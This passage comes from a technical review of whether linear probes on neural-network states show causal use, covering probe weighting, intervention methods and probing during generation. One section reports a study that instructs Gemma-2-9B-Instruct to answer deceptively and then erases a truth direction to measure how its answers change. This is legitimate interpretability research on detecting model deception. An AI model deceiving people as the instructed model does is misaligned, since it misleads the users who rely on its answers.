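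Both parts of this intervention are difficult. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers extract the property, so Harding suggests reducing the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for those layers. A state also carries information about many properties. Suppose BERT has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly ranks "waves" above "wave". An edit meant to erase whether the subject is singular might also erase which noun is the subject. BERT would then do worse even if it had never used the property being tested.

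The third criterion exists because researchers want to explain failures as well as successes. In one of Harding's hypothetical examples, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. A probe's score alone can't test that explanation. If the explanation is right, changing the state so that the later layers treat the word as a noun should correct the classification.

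*Representation in large language models* (2025) includes conditions close to Harding's first two, but drops the misrepresentation criterion and argues that a general theory shouldn't make representation relative to a particular task. Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim that they are strictly necessary and sufficient. Harding also notes that machine-learning researchers often call any internal state a "representation". A paper that claims a model represents age may therefore have no evidence beyond a probe's score.

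### Attributes that are used but hard to read

A network can also depend on an attribute that a linear probe can't read, such as the product of two independent ±1 features. If the next layer multiplies the features and outputs the result, the output depends entirely on their product, even though a linear probe for that product has an R² of 0.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a less extreme mismatch in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and makes a token from each. They trained it to count up to ten black squares and rectangles on a grid, until it made no errors. It computes its answer from an extra token, CLS, which gathers information from the patches.

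In one test, researchers took an image with two objects and a copy with one of them removed. They copied the network's activations for the remaining object from the two-object run into the one-object run. That object's patch looked the same in both images, but copying its activations in the middle layers changed the network's answer from 1 to 2. Linear probes could only weakly recover the total count from object tokens in these layers.

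The results reversed in the final layers. Probes on the object tokens were more than 90% accurate, but swapping those tokens' states no longer changed the answer. Probes on the CLS token reached the same accuracy by the middle layers, yet swapping its state changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the middle layers reads from the object tokens and is still adding information to the CLS token. By the final layers, the CLS token no longer depends on the others, so the count in the object tokens has no further effect.

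The middle-layer result doesn't show that object tokens carry an accurate count that the probes missed. The first image had three objects, and the second had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's state from the first to the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, never to 3. Huang and Chang point out that swapping a token's whole state shows that the token matters, but not whether it carries the count itself or an intermediate signal that later layers use to compute it.

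## Whether the probe's direction is the one the model uses

Most tests of use change a state along the probe direction. If the output stays the same, the model may still use the attribute but read it along another direction, because the probe is fitted to predict the attribute accurately, regardless of what later layers do with the state. Suppose the model that recommends exercises does use age. A researcher could fit an age probe with a high R², swap ages along its direction, get the same exercises, and wrongly conclude that the recommendations don't depend on age.

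### How a nearly constant component gets a large weight

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain this failure in a workshop paper, *Pretty Linear Liars*, using a formula for the probe's weights. The formula uses principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the states vary along them. The states' coordinates along these directions are uncorrelated, so ridge regression sets the weight on each component independently of the others.

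Take one component, and let z be a state's coordinate along it and y the label, both with their means subtracted. The weight w makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(wz − y)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz² + λ) = Σzy. Dividing both sides by the number of examples n and rearranging gives

w = covariance of z and y / (variance of z + λ/n)

Least squares sets λ = 0, so the weight is the covariance divided by the variance alone. If a component hardly varies, dividing by its variance turns even a tiny covariance into a huge weight.

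Suppose a state has two components, and the network computes its output from A alone. The attribute has a variance of 1.

| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 100 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the attribute | 8 | 0.001 |
| Contribution to R² | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| Least-squares weight | 0.08 | 10 |
| Ridge weight, with λ/n = 1 | 0.079 | 0.001 |

The least-squares probe has an R² of 0.65. Nearly all of that comes from A, but the probe direction points almost exactly along B. If two inputs have states that differ by 10 along A and not at all along B, swapping the value along the probe direction moves A by 0.0006, not the 10 it should, and moves B by 0.08, so the output stays practically the same. The ridge probe has a slightly lower R² of 0.64, but the same swap along its direction moves A by almost exactly 10.

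The small covariance on B can come from chance. If a component is unrelated to the attribute, its covariance with the labels in a sample of n examples is typically about σ_z σ_y/√n, where σ_z and σ_y are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the labels. Dividing by the variance σ_z² gives a least-squares weight of about σ_y/(σ_z√n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks. This is overfitting, and a held-out score can reveal it. The covariance can also be real, in which case it appears in new data too, and including the component in the probe raises held-out R² even if no later layer reads that component.

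As λ becomes very large, the weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the attribute. Ridge regression therefore doesn't simply favor the components that vary most, since a component that varies a great deal but is unrelated to the attribute still gets no weight.

### Weights that cancel noise

Neuroscientists had a related problem when they tried to locate brain activity from the weights of their decoders. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) describe two sensors. One records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best decoder gives both sensors equally large weights, even though the second contains none of the signal. In another example, the best classifier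 gives a sensor with no signal twice the weight of the other sensor. Including the sensor with no signal raises the correlation with the correct class from 0.83 to 0.92.

These weights improve predictions on new data too, and they don't result from overfitting or from a component that barely varies. They are misleading only as a guide to where the signal is.

The same thing could happen in the interviews. Suppose h₁ is the speaker's age plus some recording noise, and h₂ is the noise alone. The probe h₁ − h₂ then has an R² of 1. With a noise level of 5, a 30-year-old has the state (35, 5) and a 70-year-old has (75, 5). Replacing the first state's component along the probe direction with the second's gives (55, −15). A model that computes h₁ − h₂ gets the intended age of 70 from this state. If the model reads only h₁, the swap raises its value from 35 to 55 instead of 75, so the swap looks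 half as effective.

Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into a pattern, which shows how the state changes when the attribute changes. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the states,

pattern = Σw

In the example, the pattern points along (1, 0). Adding 40 in that direction turns (35, 5) into (75, 5), which is the state of a 70-year-old with the same recording noise. For a least-squares probe, w = Σ⁻¹c, where c lists the covariance of each number in the state with the attribute, so the pattern is c. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe turns away from the direction that best predicts the attribute in the fitting data and approaches c, the direction in which the state changes with the attribute.

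Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes for two attributes, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. For yes/no attributes like these, the pattern is the difference between the average "yes" state and the average "no" state. Sadeghi and Becker measured each direction's AUC as a probe and its effect when added to the states of three language models. To compare the directions fairly, they scaled each direction so that it disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

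For both attributes in all three models, the directions that changed the output most were closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. This order held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and attribute, although ties counted as successes. The exact best direction for changing the output was less stable. For sentiment, a direction between the extremes had a 27–56% stronger effect than the mean difference, but that advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering.

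### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues applied the same reasoning to a numerical attribute. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999, each followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They fitted probes to predict each person's true birth year from the layer 8 hidden state at the end of their name. They then swapped the hidden states' values along each probe direction between pairs of people, and checked whether the model's predicted decade for each person changed to the other person's.

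For comparison, they found a third direction with distributed alignment search, which fits a direction to the results of interventions instead of to labels. The search starts from a random direction, interchanges values along it, and measures how far the model's predicted decade is from the donor's. It then adjusts the direction slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the interchange, measurement, and adjustment many times.

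The paper reports mean squared errors for birth years scaled to a variance of one. The R² scores below are one minus those errors, so the held-out scores are approximate. The intervention loss is the squared error of the predicted decade after a swap, so lower is better.

| Direction | R², in sample | R², held out | Intervention loss | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
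| Least squares | 0.93 | 0.62 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.75 | 0.72 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Intervention-trained | 0.31 | not reported | 6.4 | 0° |

In sample, the higher a probe's R², the higher its intervention loss. The least-squares probe has the highest R², but intervening along its direction gives a loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention. Someone who tested only this direction would conclude that the model doesn't use its layer-8 state to produce the birth year, but the other two rows contradict that.

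Held-out testing would have revealed part of the problem, since the ridge probe scores higher than the least-squares probe on held-out data. It couldn't have identified the most effective direction, whose R² is only 0.31 even in sample. A direction can strongly influence the model's answer without predicting the true year precisely.

The intervention losses are in squared decades, so their square roots give the typical error. It falls from about 3.7 decades without an effective swap to 2.7 with the ridge direction and 2.5 with the intervention-trained one. This is a substantial effect but far from full control. Some of the remaining error may come from missing or inaccurate information in the model about when the donor was born. The target is the donor's true decade, so in those cases even a perfect transfer of the model's information would miss.

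The intervention-trained direction does best, as expected, on the measure it was trained for. The ridge result is more informative, because Emneby and colleagues fitted each ridge probe only to birth years and used interventions only to choose among about a dozen values of λ. The best of those probes still pointed in nearly the same direction as the intervention-trained one. As λ increased, the error in predicting birth years rose steadily, while the intervention loss fell and then rose again. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by its intervention loss. That choice requires its own test data, for the same reason that choosing a layer does.

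They also checked whether the least-squares probe's components might change the output in combination. They ran distributed alignment search on the 100 components with the largest weights and found no direction that changed the output. Those components hold only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search didn't cover most of it.

### An inert probe that passes a held-out test

Their second experiment used a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict the output of a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model moves at random among hidden states, three in this case, and produces a visible symbol at each step. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are easy to calculate exactly, so Emneby and colleagues knew what the network should predict after any change to them.

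The test covered every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so it had no sampling noise. The least-squares probe's squared error was 0.000095, compared with 0.0040 for the ridge probe. When the probes were used to try to change the network's predictions, the squared error was 0.214 for least squares and 0.0020 for ridge. In a separate test on held-out sequences, the least-squares probe's error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but using it still did not change the network's predictions. Choosing the probe by held-out error would therefore have selected the wrong one.

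One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 92% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Variation that small may be just rounding error.

These experiments, on one attribute in one language model and on one very small network, show that least squares can choose an inert direction. They don't show that ridge regression will generally find the direction a model uses, and Emneby and colleagues say it isn't guaranteed to. Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge probes for places and dates, which avoids the most extreme version of the problem, but they chose λ by predictive accuracy, which may not give the most effective direction.

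### The true year and the model's answer

Heinzerling and Inui's study of birth years in Llama 2 13B provides the clearest positive result for a numerical attribute. They used partial least squares, which finds a few directions along which the activations have a large covariance with the label. The first direction is the list of covariances c, which ridge regression also approaches as its penalty grows.

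The paper reached an R² of 0.91 using seven of a possible 5,120 directions. Its main text doesn't state whether this score was measured on held-out data, but the same procedure found no predictive directions when the labels were shuffled, so overfitting is unlikely to explain much of it. R² was at least 0.79 for five of the six properties tested and 0.43 for the sixth, elevation.

They then moved the model's states for 100 new people along one direction at a time and asked it for their birth years. The answers generally became later as the states moved one way and earlier as they moved the other. The average rank correlation between the size of the change and the stated year was 0.84. For the philosopher Karl Popper, whose birth year the model correctly gives as 1902, moving along the fifth direction produced answers from 1880 to 2012. The first direction has the largest covariance with the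 labels, but moving along it changed the answers for Popper less regularly and produced some in the 1600s.

Rank correlation measures only whether the answers come in the right order. Moving the model's internal state for Zittau, a German town, along a population direction raised the stated population from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The direction clearly influences the number the model gives, but the size of the change isn't meaningful.

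The changes also affected properties other than the intended one. Moving a state along a birth-year direction shifted the death year the model gave for the person, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that shift is appropriate, since people born later usually die later. But averaged over all the properties, the correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model's directions may partly encode a general scale from small to large numbers, which the model converts into a year or a population depending on the question.

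Their labels were the model's own answers, whereas Emneby and colleagues used true birth years. Suppose four people were born in 1900, 1920, 1940 and 1960, and the model swaps the last two. A probe that perfectly predicts the model's answers is then off by 20 years for two people, so its squared errors against the true years total 800, while the squared deviations of the true years from their mean total 2,000. The same predictions therefore have an R² of 1 for the model's answers and 0.6 for the true years.

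A probe that predicts the model's answers can therefore have an R² of 1 even if every answer is wrong. An R² for true years measures how much correct information the probe can read from the state, whether or not the model's answer reflects it. The model's answers are the better target for finding directions that influence the output, because the answers are the output. But a high R² for them becomes less informative towards the end of the computation, where the state has to determine the next token anyway.

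The two targets differ only for people the model gets wrong, so the best test is to run the probe on those people. If the probe predicts the model's wrong year, the state probably contains what the model is about to answer. If it predicts the true year, the state contains correct information that the answer doesn't reflect, as in the word-recall experiment by Karim and colleagues.

The 0.91 also can't be compared directly with the ridge probe's 0.75. The labels and model sizes differ, and Emneby and colleagues restricted their data to a single century, which lowers R² for the same error in years.

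### Steering, interchange and erasure

Researchers change states in three main ways, and the results support different conclusions.

| Method | What it does | A change in the expected direction shows | No change could also mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a chosen amount along a direction | Later layers respond to that direction | The direction, layer or strength was wrong |
| Interchange | Copies another input's value along a direction | Later layers respond to a difference that occurs between real inputs | The model reads the attribute along another direction or from another token |
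| Erasure | Removes a direction, or everything a linear probe can read | The model needed something in the removed part | The attribute survived elsewhere or in a nonlinear form |

Steering experiments need to compare the probe's direction with other directions, because a large enough push along almost any direction can change a model's answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that predict a language model's yes/no answer from its activations before it begins its written reasoning. For every combination of model and dataset, steering along the probe's direction reversed the answer more often than steering at right angles to it. But steering at right angles also reversed a non-negligible share of answers, so not every reversal along the probe's direction is evidence that the model uses that direction.

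A failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model doesn't use an attribute. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports seven ways of choosing a direction to make a model's answers correct more often, including using the probe's weights and the difference between the mean states for right and wrong answers. Steering changed the outputs, but none of the seven methods consistently improved them on new questions. One direction, trained by trial and error to increase a reward, did so in training but did no better than a random direction on 12 new tasks. Evaluations this small could have missed a modest improvement. A model may also use an internal estimate of whether it is right, for example to set how confident its answers sound, even if changing that estimate can't make the answers correct.

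Erasure tests whether the model needs the information, rather than whether adding to it changes the output. The simplest version sets the state's value along one direction û of length 1 to zero:

h_new = h − û(û·h)

In the earlier two-component example, erasing the least-squares direction removes B and leaves A almost untouched. A new probe would still score 0.64, so an unchanged output would not show whether the model uses the attribute. Researchers can avoid this problem by fitting a new probe after each removal and erasing its direction too, until no linear probe succeeds. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, combines this kind of removal with a test of the model's behavior. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues found that how well a probe predicts a property need not correlate with the property's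 importance to the task.

LEACE, a method from 2023, removes all linearly readable information about the attribute in one step. It makes the smallest change to the states that reduces their covariance with the attribute to zero in every direction. By the weight formula, a linear probe fitted to the edited states has weights of zero and always predicts the mean. If the model does as well after the edit as before, it didn't need the attribute in a linearly readable form at that point, although it may still use a nonlinear version. If it does worse, the cause could be the loss of a correlated attribute, such as pitch in the interviews.

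### Copies of the same information

A network can keep the same information in several places, which weakens all three methods. Suppose it has two noisy copies of age, and its output depends only on the first. The noise variance is 1 in the first copy and 0.01 in the second. Least squares weights each copy in inverse proportion to its noise variance, so the unused copy gets 100 times the weight of the used one. The probe's R² is high, but swapping ages along its direction moves the used copy by only about 1% of the difference. A probe with a very large ridge penalty would weight the copies equally, and a swap along its direction would change both.

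If the output depended on the average of the two copies instead, replacing one of them would have only half the effect. The other copies could also be on different tokens or in later layers, and some networks partly compensate for a change to an earlier layer. Heinzerling and Inui dealt with this by changing five neighboring layers and up to four neighboring tokens at once, which worked better than a narrower change. However, such a broad change doesn't show exactly where the model reads the birth year.

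### States that never occur naturally

An intervention can also produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and colleagues described such a case in 2024 and called it an interpretability illusion. In Emneby and colleagues' summary of the warning, pushing a state to values that never occur naturally can activate pathways that the network does not normally use.

A state with three numbers shows how this can happen:

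h₁ = age, h₂ = 0, h₃ = age, output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is 2h₂ + h₃ and does not depend on h₁. Without intervention, h₂ is always zero, so the output equals h₃, the speaker's age. A 30-year-old's state is (30, 0, 30) and a 70-year-old's is (70, 0, 70). The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ is (1, 1, 0)/√2. Replacing the 30-year-old's value along this direction with the 70-year-old's changes the first state to (50, 20, 30), and the output becomes 2 × 20 + 30 = 70.

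The swap appears to work perfectly, yet it leaves h₃ unchanged, which is the only number that normally determines the output. The swap relies on a difference between the speakers in h₁, which has no effect on the output, and it changes the output by altering h₂, which normally never varies. Swapping h₁ alone or h₂ alone doesn't change the output, which shows that the combined swap's apparent success is misleading.

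Distributed alignment search is vulnerable to this because it selects directions for their effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues argue that they limited the risk by copying only values that a real input had produced. That helps, but the example also copies a real value along its direction and still produces a state that no input would. Comparison with the ridge probe is more reassuring, because ridge regression gives no weight to a component that never varies and so has no covariance with the label. The ridge probe's direction is only 26.3° from the intervention-trained direction, which suggests that dormant components like h₂ make up only a small part of the latter.

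### Two erasure experiments with opposite results

Two 2026 studies erased directions associated with a probe and reached different results. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, erasing probe directions had no more effect than erasing random ones, even though the probes predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a Sudoku digit broke the rule for its row, column or box. Setting the network's entire high-level state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, from 81.8%.

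The network therefore depends on that state, but it may also use information about broken rules. When the researchers refitted a Sudoku probe with a different random seed, the new direction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the original. In mazes, some probes were 78–85% accurate even though their directions in the high-level state were almost unrelated from one seed to the next. If many directions predict an attribute about equally well, erasing one of them probably leaves most of the information in place.

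Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model, true and false statements and instructed it to answer deceptively. Erasing a direction for truth from its states in layer 20 reversed 18.1% of its "True" or "False" answers. Removing 16 random features that a separate network had identified in the model's states reversed 0.7%. Removing features isn't exactly equivalent to erasing one whole direction, so the study doesn't show how many answers erasing a random direction would have reversed.

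The two studies' results may differ partly because the researchers found their directions in different ways. The Sudoku study used the weights of ordinary probes. The truth direction came from a regression that ran the other way, predicting the states from whether the statement was true and whether it contained a negation. It is therefore close to what Haufe and colleagues call a pattern, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that such directions should affect the output more. But the studies also differ in model, task and attribute, so comparing them can't show how much this choice mattered.

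Tiwari and colleagues decided against an ordinary logistic probe because its most heavily weighted features changed almost completely with the penalty they chose. With the strongest penalty, the top 30 features had an overlap score of only 0.07 with those of the unpenalized probe, where 1 would mean identical sets. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100% whatever the penalty, so it could not be used to choose between the resulting directions.

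Even the truth direction explains only part of the model's behavior, since about 82% of the answers stayed the same without it. In a follow-up, Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 features that were both aligned with the truth direction and influential on the answer. Of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Removing the features made the model answer "True" less often, but it did not make the model tell the truth more often.

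## Recorded input and the model's own generation

Most of the experiments so far tested models on prompts written by researchers and recorded one short answer. Probe scores usually come from the same kind of input. The interview score of 0.8, for example, describes a model's states while it processes other people's speech. Whether the score also applies to speech the model produces depends partly on how the model computes its states when it generates.

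### The same text gives the same state

Most language models are autoregressive transformers, which generate text one token at a time. Each state depends only on the tokens up to that position:

state at layer ℓ and position t = f_ℓ(x₁, x₂, …, x_t)

This formula doesn't depend on who wrote the tokens. If a model writes a paragraph and a researcher later feeds the same prompt and paragraph back to it, the states are the same apart from small rounding differences, and so are a probe's predictions. The model has no separate reading and writing modes. Even on recorded text, it computes probabilities for the next token at every position, though nobody samples from them.

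Authorship can still affect the states if the tokens indicate who wrote the text. Chat models use special tokens to separate the user's turns from their own. The same sentence therefore follows a different prefix in a user's message than in a reply, and produces different states.

A model's own text also differs from recorded text, which can change a probe's score even if the probe's typical error is the same on both. For example, if the standard deviation of the model's speaking pace is half that of the recorded speakers' paces, R² falls from 0.8 to 0.2 with the same typical error. The error may also grow, because the model may speak in ways that none of the recorded speakers did.

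The attribute a probe predicts can become ambiguous when the model generates its own text. In a recorded interview, the speaker's age is the age of a particular person. During a chatbot's reply, an age probe might detect the user's age, or the age of the kind of person who would write such a reply. Fitting the probe on recordings of single speakers doesn't determine which it will detect.

Some outputs should not depend on the attribute, as a transcription should not depend on age. A transformer computes next-token probabilities for recorded text, so researchers don't need to generate anything to compare what a probe recovers with what the model's own output layer would reveal. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at every layer in *From Representation to Readout*, a study of how models reveal which texts they were trained on. They measured how much a linear probe improved next-token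 predictions, and then how much the model's own output layer improved them when applied directly to the same state.

Some of the models had undergone reinforcement learning designed to expose their training data. This training changed the probe's information by between −0.10 and +0.05 nats, a logarithmic unit, but lowered the output layer's by as much as 0.83, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by more than half. Further training can therefore change a model's predictions while leaving the probe's results almost the same. Dai and colleagues call the output layer's information "used information", but it measures what that layer can extract from a state, not whether changing the state would change the output.

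### Observed and imagined states in Dreamer

Some models do compute their states differently when they generate. Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how an environment responds to actions. DreamerV3, a recent version, has a state of 1,536 numbers in two parts. One part, h, carries information forward from the previous step and the last action, a:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})

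The other part, z, describes the current moment. The model computes it in one of two ways:

- **Observing:** z_t comes from h_t and the current image.
- **Imagining:** z_t comes from h_t alone.

When the model receives images, each one can correct errors in its last prediction, but when it generates a sequence without them, each prediction builds on the one before. In *Dream to Control* (2019), the paper that introduced Dreamer, the agent learns behavior from these generated, or "imagined", sequences. Each starts from a state in a real past episode and then follows the model's predictions, with the agent choosing the actions.

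The argument about identical prefixes is no longer enough, because by step 20 the observed state has been corrected by 20 images and the imagined state by none. Suppose a ball's position has a variance of 1 at every step, each prediction adds an independent error with a variance of 0.05, and each image removes 90% of the accumulated error. While the model observes, the error variance settles at about 0.0005, so a perfect probe has an R² of 0.9995. While it imagines, the error variance grows by 0.05 per step, so R² falls to 0.5 after 10 steps, 0 after 20 and −0.5 after 30.

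These scores compare the imagined ball with the real one, so a probe could have an R² of 0 after 20 steps and still recover the imagined position perfectly. To check, a researcher could use the model's decoder to turn the imagined states into images, measure the ball's position in them, and use those positions as the labels.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared observed and imagined states in three kinds of world model, including DreamerV3. They gave each model the start of a recorded episode and all the recorded actions, and let it predict the states that followed. They computed an R² between these predicted states and the states the model inferred from the recorded images. This score covers the whole state, not a particular attribute.

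They first used a simulation to show that probes can miss bad predictions entirely. The task was to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart. They gave a planning program the exact position and velocity of the cart and pole, and added noise only to its predictions. R² for decoding the current state therefore stayed at 1 at every noise level, while the accuracy of the predicted sequences and the planner's reward both fell.

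Trained models can differ in the same way. The table shows two models on the same task. Each received one image at a time together with the true velocities, which stopped once it began to predict:

| | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity error on observed states, compared with a shuffled-label probe | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| R² of predicted states after 10 steps | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| R² of predicted states after 30 steps | 0.05 | 0.94 |
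| Task reward | 865 | 195 |

Probes recovered velocity almost equally well from the two models' observed states. Thirty steps later, TD-MPC2's predictions were barely better than guessing the average state, while LeWM's were still accurate. Yet TD-MPC2 earned higher rewards. It learns a controller together with its world model, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the controller can make up for poor predictions. LeWM relies on a separate planner, and swinging up the pole takes longer than the 30 steps of prediction they tested. So neither a good probe score nor a high reward showed that a model could predict accurately on its own.

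Adding true velocities to the images greatly improved the other two models' predictions but not DreamerV3's. This may be because the velocities entered DreamerV3's state only through the observing path, so the imagining path had to work without them.

A probe fitted to observed states may also do badly on imagined ones because its training data included no states like them. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a related problem with decoders, the networks that turn states back into physical quantities. It compares a standard decoder with one from a model trained to decode its own free-running predictions. When imagined states had drifted from the observed ones by 30% of the typical distance between unrelated states, the standard decoder had an error of 0.38 and the other had an error of 0.28. Some of the apparent loss of information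 during imagination can therefore come from the decoder or probe.

Decoding and prediction stability can also improve together. *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes* (2025) describes a game model trained both to predict the next state and to make the player's position and velocity linearly readable. Position and velocity became easier to decode, and the model's predictions drifted less, though only in some parts of the game.

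### Video generators and recorded video

Video diffusion models start with random noise and remove it over many steps, processing the whole clip at each step. As in an ordinary transformer, the same input (here the noisy clip, the step and the text prompt) gives the same states. To study such a model on a recorded video, researchers have to construct a noisy clip like those the model would encounter while generating that video.

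Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (*Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, 2026) took the simplest approach and added random noise to simulated videos of rolling, colliding and flying balls. They ran one denoising step in each of three models and fitted ridge probes to the models' internal states. R² for the strength of gravity was between 0.41 and 0.81 from the states at a single moment of the clip, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 from the compressed video that the models work on. Gravity is visible only in how motion changes over time, so the models had combined information from several moments.

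These high scores come from videos that a physics simulator produced, but the videos that such models generate often break physical laws. Kneifl and colleagues acknowledge that the states they used don't lie on the model's own path from noise to video.

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tried to stay on that path by running the generation process backwards from a finished video to noise. In simulated videos of a thrown ball, linear probes at the best layer then recovered the starting position with an R² of about 1.00 and the starting velocity with an R² of 0.88 to 0.99, depending on the model.

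The probe's results depended on how precisely the path was reversed. With 100 backward steps, a probe on the model Wan-1.3B distinguished physically possible videos from impossible ones with 82% accuracy. With 20 steps, accuracy fell to 57%, close to chance, although running the model forwards again reproduced the original video with only a mild loss of quality. A visually faithful reconstruction is therefore not enough to show that the intermediate states match those the model would pass through.

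Both studies also tested what affects the generated video. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time. In Wan-1.3B, layer 22 was the most readable, but disturbing layers 3 to 5 most reduced the video's physical plausibility, as measured by the same kind of probe. Kneifl and colleagues regenerated videos in which a ball had rolled left, this time pushing the states along a probe's "right" direction. This made the ball roll right more often than text prompting did. Text prompting worked in 30% of cases for one model and in under 5% for the other two. Pushing along the "left" direction never made the ball roll right.

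The evidence for the direction a ball rolls in is therefore good in both settings, but the only options were left and right. Kneifl and colleagues found no working intervention for the other physical properties, such as speed and gravity, whose R² scores were the main result.

None of these video and world-model studies reports an R² for the same attribute on both recorded input and free-running generation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider come closest, but they give velocity errors only for observed states. For video, it would be straightforward in principle to generate clips of a rolling ball, track the ball to measure its speed, and apply the probe fitted on recorded clips to the model's states during generation.

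A drop in R² might come only from the probe's scale. Kneifl and colleagues tested probes on scenes with a different floor, object, camera angle or number of balls, keeping each probe's direction and refitting only its scale and constant on ten new videos. Compared with the original scenes, the median R² fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for one model and from 0.98 to 0.91 for another. For the third model it fell from 0.84 to 0.30, so in that model the direction itself carried over poorly.

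### Two models with the same score

An invented example shows how models with equal scores on recordings can behave differently. Two voice assistants, A and B, listen to a question and answer aloud. Users speak at an average of 4 syllables per second, with a standard deviation of 1. Assistant A partly adapts to the user's pace. If a user speaks one syllable per second faster than average, A speeds up by half a syllable per second. A's pace also varies randomly with a variance of 0.25, so its total variance is 0.5² × 1 + 0.25 = 0.5. Assistant B's pace has the same variance but is unrelated to the user's.

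| Measurement | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the user's pace, from states during recorded questions | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| R² for the assistant's own pace, from states halfway through its replies | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Change in the assistant's measured pace when the user is one syllable per second faster | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change in the assistant's measured pace after an intervention raises the user's pace in the state by one syllable per second | 0.5 | 0 |

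Neither R² distinguishes the two assistants. The first shows that both have readable information about the user's pace, and the second shows that both have readable information about their own. The scores concern different attributes, and in B the two paces are unrelated, so the scores together are not evidence that each assistant matches the user's pace, though they are easily misread that way.

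For the third row, the researcher plays questions at different speeds and times the replies, which requires no access to the states. This separates A from B but doesn't show what A responds to. Suppose a third assistant, C, speeds up when users are loud, and fast speakers in the recordings also tend to be loud. C could match A in the first three rows. The intervention swaps in a faster speaker's pace without changing the recorded question. This would separate A from C, as long as the probe direction tracks pace and not loudness. An unchanged output could also mean that the direction or layer was wrong.

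### Echoes in generated text

The high score in the second row of the table, 0.90, may show only that the state contains a record of what the assistant has already said. Halfway through a reply, the assistant's input includes several seconds of its own speech, and a probe can recover the pace from that. The same problem affects any probe on generated text. A probe for a chatbot's mood may detect the cheerful words it has just written, and a probe for its confidence may detect phrases like "I'm not sure".

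One remedy is to probe before the attribute appears in the output. At the last moment before the reply, A's state can predict its coming pace only through the user's. The user's pace accounts for 0.25 of the 0.5 variance in A's pace, and the probe recovers 80% of it, so

R² = 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.4

Before the reply begins, B's score is 0, assuming its random variation arises only once it starts generating text. The assistants' scores differ clearly at that point but are equal in the middle of the reply.

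A probe applied early in a reply may still detect only the next few words. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) studied this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using language models that reason in writing before they answer. They gave the models puzzles with several candidate answers and examined replies that mentioned a wrong candidate before the correct one but ended with the correct answer. At the token just before the first mention of the wrong candidate, they fitted one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer.

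In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was 96.6% accurate, compared with about 23% for guessing. The second probe, for the final answer, was 22.1% accurate, compared with about 19% for guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar gap. The second probe succeeded when Han and colleagues artificially added a final-answer signal at a tenth of its full strength, so its low score isn't explained by an inability to detect such a signal. But an artificial signal may be easier to detect than a natural one.

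They also followed the final answer toward the point where the model wrote it in its conclusion:

| Position | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 18% |
| 4 tokens before | 39% |
| 1 token before | 86% |
| 2 tokens after | 39% |

In this task, the probe mostly detected a word that was about to appear. A study that probed only the token before the answer could have concluded that the model had determined the answer much earlier.

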